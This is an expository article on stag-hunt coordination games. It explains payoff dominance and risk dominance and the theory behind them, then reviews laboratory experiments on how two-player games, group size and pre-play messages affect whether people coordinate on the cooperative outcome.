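# Stag-Hunt Experiments: Do People Play the Risk-Dominant Equilibrium?

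## What is a stag hunt, and which outcome does risk dominance predict?

A stag hunt is a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but this works only if the others cooperate too, while a safer action guarantees less. In game theory, a game is a situation in which what each person earns depends on what the others choose. The name comes from a 1755 story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a party of hunters can catch a stag only if each man keeps to his post. A hunter who sees a hare run past can leave and catch it alone, but his companions then lose the stag. According to Gold and Colman's *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (2018), the philosopher David Lewis brought the story into game theory in 1969.

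Economists and political scientists have since found the same structure in bank runs, currency attacks, technologies worth adopting only if enough others adopt them, and the security dilemma between states. In each case, a person can know the rules and every payoff but not what the others will do. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, write that deduction alone cannot turn this strategic uncertainty into probabilities. Theorists have proposed two main rules for predicting the outcome, payoff dominance and risk dominance, which give opposite answers in many stag hunts. Since 1990, experimenters have paid volunteers to play such games and recorded their choices.

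### The payoffs

The two-player version needs only four numbers. The table gives what one player earns; the other player faces the same table.

| Own choice | Other player chooses stag | Other player chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | R | S |
| Hare | T | P |

The game is a stag hunt if R exceeds T, P exceeds S, and R exceeds P. The first condition makes stag the better reply to stag, and the second makes hare the better reply to hare. "Both stag" and "both hare" are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The third condition makes "both stag" better for everyone. Ending up at "both hare" is called a coordination failure, because another equilibrium would have been better for both players.

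The prisoner's dilemma differs from the stag hunt in one inequality. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) exceeds the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), so a player gains by defecting even when certain that the other will cooperate, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In a stag hunt, a player who is certain that the other will choose stag gains nothing by choosing hare. Cooperation can still fail if players doubt that their partner will choose stag, or worry that their partner doubts them.

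### Payoff dominance, risk dominance and the basin of attraction

The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one every player prefers, which in a stag hunt is always "both stag". In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better choice if the other player is equally likely to choose either action. In a stag hunt, this can be "both stag" or "both hare", depending on the payoffs.

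A finer measure shows how much doubt the cooperative choice can bear. Suppose the other player chooses hare with probability q. Stag then earns (1 − q)R + qS on average and hare earns (1 − q)T + qP. Choosing stag gains R − T when the partner also chooses stag and loses P − S when the partner does not, so stag remains a best choice as long as (1 − q)(R − T) is at least q(P − S). The highest q that satisfies this is the basin of attraction of stag:

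basin of stag = (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Stag is risk dominant when its basin exceeds one half.

The standard laboratory example is the game from Cooper and colleagues (1992), which *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) identifies as the first experiment on the two-player stag hunt. If both players choose stag, each gets 1,000 points. A player who chooses stag alone gets 0, and a player who chooses hare gets 800 whatever the other does. So R − T is 200, P − S is 800, and stag's basin of attraction is 200/1,000, or 0.2. Stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other player chooses it with probability above 0.8. If the other player is equally likely to choose either, stag is worth 500 on average and hare 800, so hare is risk dominant by a wide margin.

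An action can be risk dominant without being the safest choice. If hare yielded 400 instead of 800, the basin of stag would rise to 0.6 and stag would become risk dominant, although a player choosing it could still end up with nothing and hare would still carry no risk. Risk dominance also does not refer to risk aversion. The formula treats the payoffs as the players' true valuations, and Dal Bó and colleagues note that the basin of stag is smaller for risk-averse people. Several experimenters, including Cooper and colleagues, have dealt with this by paying participants in chances of winning a prize rather than directly in money, which in theory should make them care only about the average number of points.

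The table compares the laboratory game with three others. The second row is the variant just described. The third is a stag hunt that the game theorist Robert Aumann used to argue against payoff dominance. The fourth, the Hi-Lo game, is the simplest version of the problem. Two players earn something only if they make the same choice, and matching on one choice pays twice as much as matching on the other.

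| Game | R | S | T | P | Basin of stag | Risk-dominant action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory game | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 0.20 | Hare |
| Laboratory game with a poorer hare | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0.60 | Stag |
| Aumann's stag hunt | 9 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0.125 | Hare |
| Hi-Lo | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | Stag (the high match) |

### The case for payoff dominance, and Aumann's objection

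John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out both criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance, in their 1988 book on equilibrium selection. They formally defined risk dominance and, for two-player games with two actions, supported it with a short list of axioms. But where the two criteria conflict, they put payoff dominance first because they assumed that rational players can rely on one another's collective rationality. They had doubts about this ranking themselves, and van Damme (2002), in his survey *Strategic Equilibrium*, finds their arguments for it not fully convincing.

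A natural defence of stag, which goes back to Thomas Schelling's work on tacit bargaining, is that players who could talk would persuade each other to choose stag, and since both know this, they can choose it without talking. Aumann (1990) disputed that talking would lead them to stag. In his game from the table, a player who privately means to choose hare earns 8 if the partner chooses stag and only 7 if the partner chooses hare, so has good reason to promise stag. A player who really means to choose stag will make the same promise, so the partner learns nothing from it, and an imagined conversation can hardly do more than a real one. This objection applies only when T is larger than P. In the 1,000/0/800 game, a hare player gets 800 either way and gains nothing by misleading the partner.

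Gold and Colman report that Aumann's argument persuaded Harsanyi to abandon the payoff-dominance principle. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) proposed a replacement that measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these incentives to calculate a theoretical probability for every equilibrium, and selects the most probable one.

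Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, ask whether the reader would take a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting is the payoff-dominant choice, but its expected payoff is positive only if the stranger accepts with probability above 0.9, so its basin is only 0.1. They expect many people to hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

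Payoff dominance still has defenders, who have tried to justify it rather than assume it as an axiom. Gold and Colman favour team reasoning, in which each player asks "what should we do?" and then carries out their own part of the answer. Stag is clearly the right choice for players who reason like this and know that the others do too. But the theory doesn't give players a reason to start thinking as a team, and Gold and Colman see large, probably insuperable problems in showing that rationality requires it. Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014), in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, suggest instead that people use a mental shortcut, choosing as though their partner could foresee their choice and would make the best reply to it. Since the best reply to either choice is to match it, players who reason this way choose stag, which pays more when both choose it. Both ideas recommend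 stag in every stag hunt, whether hare pays 1 point or 999, so they cannot easily explain behaviour that changes with the payoffs.

The argument for risk dominance also has a gap, because it doesn't explain why a player should think the partner is equally likely to choose either action. Gold and Colman call this inference fallacious. The partner is an intelligent person working through the same problem. If assuming equal odds settled what one player should do, the partner could work that out too and would no longer be equally likely to choose either action. In the early 1990s, theorists found two ways to reach risk dominance without simply assuming equal odds.

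### Risk dominance from slight uncertainty about payoffs

The first derivation, from Van Damme and Carlsson's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), gives each player a private, slightly inaccurate reading of the payoffs. They proved that in games with two players and two actions, as the inaccuracy approaches zero, ruling out actions that are never worth taking leaves both players with only the risk-dominant choice.

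Suppose that in Rousseau's stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 1,000 to each of two hunters, and a hunter who pursues it alone gets nothing. The value of hunting hare depends on how many hares there are, which each hunter estimates with an error of up to 20 points either way. A hunter whose estimate is above 1,000 hunts hare regardless of what the other does. A hunter whose estimate is 990 would slightly prefer a shared stag, but there is more than a one-in-four chance that the other hunter's estimate is above 1,000 and so the other will hunt hare. Hunting stag is then worth less than 750 on average, so this hunter also chooses hare. A hunter whose estimate is 980 therefore expects anyone with an estimate of 990 or more to hunt hare, and chooses hare for the same reason. The argument repeats for successively lower estimates.

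The downward chain of reasoning stops at 500. Wherever the border is, a hunter whose estimate falls on it thinks the other hunter's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it. Hunting stag is therefore worth 500 on average to that hunter, and hare is better only if it is worth more than 500. A matching chain of reasoning starts at the bottom, where hares are so scarce that hunting them is worse than coming home with nothing, and it also ends at 500. The hunter at the border thus has a reason to hold the fifty-fifty belief used to define risk dominance. In the laboratory game hare pays 800, well above the border.

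This result depends on the structure of the errors, not their size. Both hunters have to be estimating the same thing. Van Damme and Carlsson also considered a case closer to what Rousseau wrote, in which each hunter independently finds a hare with some small probability. Neither hunter can then infer the other's luck from his own, and "both stag" can survive as an equilibrium. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare add a second condition, that the players' private errors must become small relative to their shared uncertainty about the payoffs. If the two shrink together in the right proportion, the border can fall anywhere and either equilibrium can be selected. In a laboratory the experimenter usually tells everyone the exact payoffs, so the theory applies only if people behave *as if* they were slightly unsure of them.

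"The risk-dominant equilibrium" has a single agreed meaning only in the two-player game, because the theories disagree when there are more players. Suppose that stag pays 1 if everybody chooses it and 0 otherwise, and that hare always pays x. For two players, Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance and the payoff-uncertainty argument both select stag when x is below one half. For three players, the limit is about 0.38 under risk dominance and one third under payoff uncertainty, according to the formulas that van Damme gives. Both limits keep falling as the group grows, so stag should be harder to sustain in larger groups under either theory.

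### Risk dominance from learning with rare mistakes

The second derivation requires much less of the players. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, modelled a game that different people play repeatedly. Each player chooses the best reply to an incomplete record of past play, but occasionally someone makes a mistake. Young showed that when mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time in the long run at one equilibrium. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied a similar process. In a two-player stag hunt, the favoured equilibrium is the risk-dominant one. Van Damme attributes this to its larger basin of attraction, which makes it easier to reach and harder to leave.

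Suppose 100 people play the laboratory game, each choosing the best reply to what the whole population did last time. If everyone is choosing stag, hare becomes the better reply once slightly more than 20 people choose it by mistake at the same time, whereas it takes more than 80 simultaneous mistakes to make stag the better reply when everyone is choosing hare. Both are improbable, but the second is so much less likely that over a long enough history the population will nearly always be choosing hare.

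Experiments may not run long enough for this prediction to apply. Twenty people rarely make a mistake at the same time, and the eight experiments whose data Dal Bó and colleagues pooled ran for between 8 and 75 rounds. Over so few rounds, where a group starts may matter more than where it would eventually settle. If nine in ten people choose stag in the first round of the 1,000/0/800 game, stag is the best reply to what they have just seen, and a group that learns from experience will keep choosing it even though hare is risk dominant.

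### What a test needs

The two derivations imply different timing. If people reason their way to risk dominance, their first choices should show it, but if they learn it, their first choices could be almost anything and the pattern should appear later. An experiment therefore needs enough rounds to tell the two apart, preferably with new partners each round, because people who keep the same partner can also try to build trust or teach each other. Dal Bó and colleagues compare round 1 with round 8, the last round that all eight of the earlier experiments reached.

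A test of risk dominance also needs the right mix of games. Risk dominance and payoff dominance predict different outcomes when hare is risk dominant, so most experimenters have chosen games of that kind. Of the 18 sets of payoffs in the pooled data, hare was risk dominant in 14 and stag in two. The basin of stag was between one fifth and one third in nearly three quarters of the 18. A volunteer who chooses hare when it is risk dominant may be following risk dominance or may like a guaranteed payment. The variant in which hare pays 400 can separate these motives, because risk dominance favours stag there while caution still favours hare.

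Games in which payoff dominance and risk dominance favor the same action test both criteria, and people do not always choose that action. Pulford and colleagues cite evidence that more than 96% of players coordinate on the better outcome in Hi-Lo. But *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* describes a different two-action game in which only half of the subjects chose the action that both criteria favor.

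## Do two players choose the risk-dominant action?

In the first plain stag-hunt experiment, nearly everyone ended up choosing the risk-dominant action. Later experimenters found groups that kept choosing stag even though hare was risk dominant. The results bear on three claims: that risk dominance predicts people's first choices, that it predicts which action they settle on with experience, and that stag becomes more common as its basin of attraction grows.

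### The early experiments

In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1990) began with a stag hunt with a third action added. This action was cooperative but "dominated", meaning that another action always paid more, whatever the partner did. Most players avoided it and reached one of the two stag-hunt equilibria, though not always the better one.

The equilibrium that players reached could depend on what stag and hare would have earned against a dominated action, although in theory such an action should make no difference because no sensible player chooses it. In an earlier version of the paper, Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987) suggested that players start by allowing for some chance that their partner is a cooperator, who would choose the dominated action. If a player puts that chance at one in ten, an action that pays 1,000 against a cooperator gains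 100 points on average over one that pays nothing, which may be enough to change the player's choice between stag and hare.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested the plain two-action game with payoffs of 1,000/0/800. In the treatment without messages, about 30 people played 22 rounds with changing partners. Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, compiled data from ten experiments and reports that 57% of these players chose stag in the first round, 27% a quarter of the way through, and 3% in the last round. With 57% choosing stag, a stag player could expect 570 points and a hare player got 800, so switching to hare was a sensible response to what people saw.

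Straub (1995), in *Risk Dominance and Coordination Failures in Static Games*, tested five sets of payoffs and concluded that coordination failure occurs only when hare is risk dominant, and not always then. In one game, stag's basin of attraction was one third, which made hare risk dominant, but nine of the ten players still chose stag in round 8. Each game had only ten players, each of whom played every other once over nine rounds. Because the players learned from one another, their choices were not independent, and Straub had in effect one observation per game.

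Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues (2003), in *Playing safe in coordination games*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Cooper and colleagues. Their players chose stag "more often than not", which the researchers took as support for payoff dominance. Among the 160 people who changed partners every round, the share choosing stag rose from 61% in the first round to 66% in the last.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of games. In two of the four games that Schmidt and colleagues used, the basin of stag was one half, so neither action was risk dominant. In Dal Bó and colleagues' pooled data, about 90% of people playing games with that basin chose stag by round 8. Another of the four games had a basin of 0.25, where stag had fallen to 20%. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) also point out in *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments, that Schmidt and colleagues' players responded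 to changes in risk dominance but not payoff dominance.

### Three games with the same basin

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) asked whether the optimization premium, which is how much more a player earns from the best response than from the other action, affects how people play. They had 192 people each play one of three games for 75 rounds, randomly matched within groups of eight.

| Optimization premium | R | S | T | P | Basin of stag | Stag in round 75 |
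|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Middle | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Smallest | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 0.2 | 44% |

This experiment cannot show that stag is rarer when its basin is smaller, because the basin was 0.2 in all three games.

Battalio and colleagues explained the differences through learning. Across the three games, 63% of people chose stag in round 1, but stag was the best response only if more than 80% chose it. Against such a population, players earned more per round by choosing hare than by choosing stag: about 8.8 more in the game with the largest premium, 4.4 more in the middle game and 2.6 more in the game with the smallest. Players who gain more from switching have more reason to notice the difference and switch. If more than 80% had started with stag, players would have learned to choose stag instead, and fastest where the premium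 was largest. On this account, the premium affects how quickly a group moves but not which way, which depends on the basin and the opening choices.

Learning cannot be the whole explanation, because the games already differed in round 1, when 53% chose stag in the game with the largest premium and 70% in the middle game. Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen (2012) offered another reason in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*. In the game with the largest premium, hare pays either 35 or 40, so it carries little risk. In the game with the smallest premium, it pays 42 or 12, so it is risky too. Their measure of relative riskiness divides the spread of hare's payoffs by the spread of stag's. It rises from 0.11 to 0.67 as the premium shrinks across the three games, so Battalio and colleagues had changed both the premium and the relative riskiness.

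Dubois and colleagues separated the effects of the premium and relative riskiness with three new treatments, again with 192 people, 75 rounds and a basin of 0.2 throughout. When they made hare relatively safer without changing the premium, stag became much rarer. When they raised the premium without changing relative riskiness, the frequency of stag didn't change. They confirmed that people choose the best response more often and react more to earlier rounds when the premium is larger. The premium therefore seems to affect how people learn, while the relative safety of hare seems to affect how many choose it.

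### Pooled data and sixteen games at once

Dal Bó and colleagues provide the broadest test, with pooled data from 970 people in 90 sessions. In games where the basin of stag was below one half, the share choosing stag in round 8 ranged from 0% to 90%. Even among games with a basin of 0.2, it ranged from 13% to 71%. Some of this variation comes from the experiments' designs. Stag was more common where the same two people could expect to meet more often. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Clark and Sefton (2001) in which 60% of people with a fixed partner chose stag in the first round, compared with 30% of people with changing partners.

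To remove such differences, Dal Bó and colleagues ran an experiment at Brown University. In each of 15 rounds, 70 students played 16 stag hunts, all shown on one screen. Nobody met the same partner twice. Each player earned 90 if both chose stag and 60 if both chose hare. The payoff for choosing stag alone (S) varied from 10 to 40, and the payoff for choosing hare against stag (T) varied from 25 to 85. Stag's basin therefore ranged from 0.09 to 0.77, and stag was risk dominant in half of the games. The table shows nine of the games.

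| T | S | Basin of stag | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.38 | 47% | 20% |
| 65 | 30 | 0.45 | 56% | 36% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 40 | 0.56 | 73% | 84% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

Stag usually becomes more common as its basin of attraction grows, but there are clear exceptions. In round 15, only 40% of players chose stag in a game where it was risk dominant, with a basin of 0.529. In the game where stag's basin was 0.2, 50% chose stag even though hare was risk dominant by a wide margin.

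Groups playing the same game also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the game with T at 25 and S at 10, more than 90% of players in one session came to choose stag, while fewer than 20% did in another. Since the payoffs were identical, the difference must come from the players and what happened to them in earlier rounds.

People chose stag more often when they played only one game than when they saw 16 at once. Dal Bó and colleagues found this by giving two of the games to new groups who played nothing else. In the game with a basin of 0.38, stag rose with experience and became common, although hare was risk dominant and most of the people who saw all 16 games had abandoned stag. People who see many games may carry ideas from one to the next. In round 1 they chose stag more often in games whose neighbours on the screen had larger basins. This may be a better explanation than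 the difficulty of thinking about 16 games, because people behaved much as before when Dal Bó and colleagues made the single games more complicated, with five actions instead of two.

Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that risk aversion affected whether people chose hare. They repeated the 16 games with another 70 students, paying them in chances of winning $35 to remove the effect of risk aversion. The two groups differed significantly in three of the 16 games in round 1 and in none by round 15. But this method deals with attitudes to known odds, and people may separately dislike depending on someone else's decision. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues developed a way to distinguish the two by asking people what sure payment they would accept instead of playing a stag hunt, and what they would accept instead of a lottery with the same possible payoffs and stated probabilities.

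### Does risk dominance predict first choices?

When hare is the risk-dominant action, players mostly do not choose it. Silva's collection covers 182 sessions and about 2,500 people, all playing games in which hare was risk dominant or tied with stag. In 77% of these sessions, at least half the players chose stag in the first round.

Risk dominance does better in the 16-game experiment, where it predicts the majority's first-round choice in 13 games. In the other three, hare was risk dominant but most people chose stag. People therefore seem to start out more optimistic about their partners than the theory assumes, though they still respond to the payoffs. In the pooled data, people were 27 percentage points more likely to choose stag in the first round when it was risk dominant.

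Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, studied first choices more directly. Participants made a series of choices without seeing the results, so they could not adapt to one another, and they also reported what they expected others to do. Risk dominance and payoff dominance each had a separate effect. Differences in expectations accounted for the effect of risk dominance and most of the effect of payoff dominance. People seem to choose sensible replies to what they expect, but they don't all expect the even odds used to define risk dominance.

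These results count against the idea that players reason their way to the risk-dominant equilibrium before play begins, as they would in van Damme and Carlsson's model of slightly uncertain payoffs. Players might still learn to choose it.

### Does it predict where play settles?

Risk dominance has a better record in two-player games. In Silva's collection, the average share of players choosing stag fell from 61% in the first round to 37% in the last, and in 71% of sessions at least half the players were choosing hare by the end. In the 16-game experiment, by round 15 most players were choosing the risk-dominant action in 14 games and the other action in one, and they were evenly split in the remaining game.

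But many groups never move to hare. In 18% of Silva's sessions, at least 80% of the players still chose stag in the last round. The most striking exception is an experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000), described by Devetag and Ortmann. Groups of eight played 75 rounds. The experimenters changed the payoff for hare every round and shuffled the action labels so that players could not just repeat an earlier choice. When hare was risk dominant, players chose stag 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% of the time in the last ten. Devetag and Ortmann suggest that it helped that players knew they would meet the same seven people repeatedly, but this was also true in the groups of eight that Battalio and colleagues studied, where stag declined. Changing the game may have made people look for a general principle, and "choose what is best for both" is easy to find.

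The share of a group that chooses stag at the start probably explains many of the other exceptions. Silva discusses a game from Kendall (2022) in which the basin of stag was 0.46, so stag was the best response when more than 54% of the others chose it. On average, 64% chose stag in round 1, not far above that threshold. After 75 rounds, everyone in one session was choosing stag, almost everyone in another was choosing hare, and the other two sessions were split about evenly. With a basin of 0.2, the threshold is 80%, which few groups reach at the start. Risk dominance should therefore predict choices most reliably when the basin of stag is far below one half, and much less reliably when it is just below.

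### Does a larger basin make stag more common?

This is the best supported of the three claims. In the pooled data for round 8, players chose stag about 18 percentage points more often when its basin of attraction was 0.1 larger. Once Dal Bó and colleagues accounted for basin size, whether stag was risk dominant made no further difference. Stag choices in those experiments don't seem to jump at one half, where stag becomes risk dominant, although only two of the games had a basin above that point. In the 16-game experiment, however, basin size made little difference below one half, and stag choices increased steeply above it.

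The basin still leaves out some things that affect people's choices. Kendall compared the game just described with a second game that had the same basin, optimization premium and relative riskiness. If both players chose stag instead of hare, each earned only 1 point more in the first game but 71 points more in the second. By round 75, 50% of players chose stag in the first game and 88% in the second. Each game had only four sessions, but the result is hard to explain unless people care how much they can gain from cooperating.

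Silva proposes replacing the basin with "relative salience", which compares the appeal of stag's payoff with that of hare's lower risk. Across the ten experiments, it predicted final choices better than the basin did, and the basin added nothing significant once Silva included relative salience. However, stag was not risk dominant in any of the games compared. Silva's formula also gives the wrong order for the two games that ranked unexpectedly in Dal Bó and colleagues' data. It predicts more stag choices in the game with a basin of 0.529, where fewer people chose stag. Relative riskiness ranks that pair correctly but gets another wrong. It predicts more stag choices with T at 25 and S at 10 than with T at 65 and S at 40, but 57% chose stag in the first game and 84% in the second.

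## How do group size and communication change the outcome?

In a two-player stag hunt, a player can have some doubt about their partner and still do best by choosing stag. In a larger group with the same payoffs, where everyone must cooperate, a player needs to be much more confident in each of the others. The standard test is the minimum-effort game, a group stag hunt with several effort levels in which the lowest effort chosen limits what everyone earns.

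### The minimum-effort game

The game became well known through van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player picks an effort from 1 to 7 and earns:

payoff = $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort) + $0.60

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Any effort level is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, because a player who alone chooses more wastes effort, and one who chooses less lowers the minimum. A player who chooses 7 earns only $0.10 if anyone else chooses 1, whereas choosing 1 guarantees $0.70.

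The players were students at Texas A&M University. They stayed in the same groups of 14 to 16 and usually learned only the group's lowest effort after each round. Many played several versions of the game, with the versions for pairs last. The table uses the figures reported in Crawford (1991), *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*.

| Version | Chose 7 in round 1 | Chose 1 in round 1 | Later choices |
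|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 31% | 2% | 72% at effort 1 by round 10 |
| Large group, effort costs nothing | 84% | 5% | 96% at effort 7 by round 5 |
| Large group, original payoffs again | 25% | 37% | 84% at effort 1 by round 5 |
| Pairs, new partner each round | 37% | 23% | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner | 42% | 26% | 90% at effort 7 by round 7 |

Most people ended up choosing the lowest effort, though hardly anyone began there. They seem to have understood the game, since nearly all of them chose 7, the highest effort, once effort cost nothing. But when the experimenters restored the original payoffs, the same people returned to the lowest effort faster than before.

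### How reliable the others must be

One more unit of effort costs $0.10 and returns $0.20 if everyone else goes at least as high, so it pays only if the probability that *all* the others match it is at least 0.5. If each of them does so independently with probability r, that probability is r^(n−1) in a group of n. The table shows how large r must be. In the last column, the return on the group's lowest effort is doubled to $0.40, which lowers the required probability that all the others match from 0.5 to 0.25.

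| Group size | Reliability needed from each other player | With the return doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 71% | 50% |
| 5 | 84% | 71% |
| 9 | 92% | 84% |
| 15 | 95% | 91% |

A group can fail to coordinate on high effort even when most of its members start there. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, ran the original game with four groups of nine, and about 80% of the players chose 7 in the first round. If each player independently chooses 7 with an 80% probability, the chance that all eight others do so is only 17%. In three of the four groups somebody chose 1, and the others quickly lowered their efforts.

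Risk dominance starts from fifty-fifty beliefs about whether another player will match an extra unit of effort. In a pair, these beliefs make adding the unit exactly as good as not adding it. In a group of three, the chance that both others match it is only one in four, so the beliefs favour the lowest effort, as they do in any larger group. Harsanyi and Selten's theory and the payoff-uncertainty argument set different limits for larger groups, but they agree here because each step up in effort resembles a stag hunt in which hunting hare earns half as much as sharing a stag.

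Risk dominance thus predicts the large groups' final choices but not their first ones, much as in the two-player games. Crawford attributes this shift to small differences in how people interpret the same results. If 14 players are above the group's minimum and each has a 5% chance of going below it in the next round, the minimum has a 51% chance of falling. It rises only if everyone at the minimum goes up and nobody else drops to it, which happened in one of 102 rounds. Because one person can lower the minimum, large groups don't need the many simultaneous mistakes required in the two-player game and can reach the risk-dominant equilibrium within ten rounds.

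In pairs with changing partners, people who had chosen the lower effort raised it by 1.1 on average, and people who had chosen the higher effort lowered it by 1.0. These changes nearly cancelled out, which fits the tie that risk dominance predicts.

The 90% in fixed pairs reflects having a lasting partner as well as being in a small group. A person with a lasting partner can accept a loss for a few rounds by choosing 7 to teach the partner to follow, and the partner can see that following is worthwhile. In a group of fifteen, one person's example changes nothing unless the other fourteen follow it. Changing partners takes away most of the reason to teach, and the pairs with changing partners avoided the collapse without settling on 7. Only about 30 people played each version in pairs, and they had already played the large-group games.

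### What makes high effort easier to sustain

In an experiment by Brandts and Cooper (2006) with five effort levels, described by Devetag and Ortmann, groups coordinated more successfully when high effort paid more and the payoff at the lowest level stayed the same. Judging by the arithmetic, rewards should matter most in small groups. Doubling the return lowers the reliability needed from 84% to 71% in a group of five, but only from 95% to 91% in a group of fifteen.

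A rule that tolerates a few defectors helps a large group more than a small one. If the extra effort paid off whenever at least ten of the fourteen others matched it, it would be worth making even if each of them were only about 67% likely to do so. Heinemann and colleagues studied games of this kind, in which players chose between a sure payment and a larger one paid only if enough of the group also chose it. Most players underestimated the chance of success when the threshold was low and overestimated it when the threshold was high. People apparently adjust their expectations to the threshold, but not by enough.

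*Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991) tested games in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. Players in groups of nine earned more when the median was higher and lost money for being far from it. One person choosing 1 does not move the median when everyone else chooses 7. In the main version, groups began with a median of 4 or 5. According to Crawford, the median neither rose nor fell in any version while the payoffs stayed the same. When a new version with different payoffs began, three groups moved from a median of 4 to 7, and no group moved down.

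Al-Ubaydli points out that lasting differences between groups could produce the same pattern as early choices locking a group in, since a group of unusually cautious people would choose low effort in every round whatever happened in the first. The two games are also hard to compare because the penalties for mismatched effort are much steeper in the median game. A later experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2001) separated some of these factors by combining groups of five or seven with payoffs that depended on either the second-lowest or the fourth-lowest effort. Devetag and Ortmann report that first choices responded more to which effort determined payoffs than to group size.

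Starting small can also help large groups coordinate. Weber (2006) added people to groups that already coordinated well, and effort stayed high if the groups grew slowly and the newcomers knew the group's history. Newcomers who have seen a group succeed have evidence that its members are reliable, which fifteen strangers lack in their first round.

### Does a promise to choose stag mean anything?

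Cheap talk, messages before play that don't affect payoffs or bind anyone, seems like the simplest remedy for doubt. Aumann objected that a player who plans to choose hare may also promise stag, so the promise carries no information. The economist Joseph Farrell replied that this objection is compelling if players decide what to do before they decide what to say. If they speak before deciding, a player who expects the partner to believe the promise does best by keeping it.

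Three experiments bear on the dispute. Cooper and colleagues added messages to the 1,000/0/800 game, where T equals P and the objection does not apply. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared that game with one in which T is larger than P. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, used three more games of Aumann's kind and then repeated the games from the other two experiments. The table shows how often both players chose stag. One player sends a message in the one-way version, and both send one at the same time in the two-way version.

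| Experiment | R / S / T / P | No messages | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, last 11 rounds | 1,000 / 0 / 800 / 800 | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | 1,000 / 0 / 800 / 800 | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | 1,000 / 0 / 900 / 700 | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Charness, three games | 90 / 0, 10 or 50 / 80 / 70 | 16% | 86% | – |
| Charness | 1,000 / 0 / 800 / 800 | – | 72% | – |
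| Charness | 1,000 / 0 / 900 / 700 | – | 84% | – |

The results from Clark and colleagues appear to support Aumann strongly, but the payoffs also changed in another way that may explain part of the difference between the two games. People promised stag almost equally often in both games, in more than 80% of their messages. When both players had promised it, both played it 93% of the time in the first game and only 25% of the time in the second. But stag's basin of attraction also fell from 0.2 to 0.125, so a player in the second game needed to be 87.5% sure that the partner would play stag, instead of 80%. Some people may have broken their promises because they were not sure enough, rather than because they saw the promise as empty.

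Charness found high rates of stag with the same payoffs, so Aumann's incentive alone cannot make messages useless. The experiments also differed in several other ways. In Barcelona, one person in each pair wrote a message on paper, while in Manchester both players typed messages into computers. Charness could not determine which of these differences mattered.

The order of speaking and choosing did matter, as Farrell had suggested. Charness had senders in one game record their choice before writing the message, and everyone knew this. Both players then chose stag in 38% of cases, compared with 88% when the message came first and 13% without messages. Of the six groups of six, two chose stag almost every time, two quickly moved to hare and two remained mixed. By the most cautious statistical test, the results were not significantly different from those without messages.

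Promises worked in the stag hunt because a player who believed the other would choose stag had good reason to choose it too. Reluctance to break a written promise cannot explain their success. When Charness also had people play a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message form, senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only about one in ten kept the promise, and receivers rarely trusted it.

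Players do not always use credible messages to reach the better equilibrium. In a third game run by Clark and colleagues, hare paid 700 if the other player chose stag and 900 if the other player also chose hare, so a player who planned to choose hare had good reason to say so. Only about half of the messages proposed stag, and most pairs settled on hare. When both players announced hare, they kept to it 21 of 22 times, compared with 18 of 25 times when both announced stag. Many players seem to have thought the extra 100 from stag was not worth pursuing when hare offered 900 at little risk.

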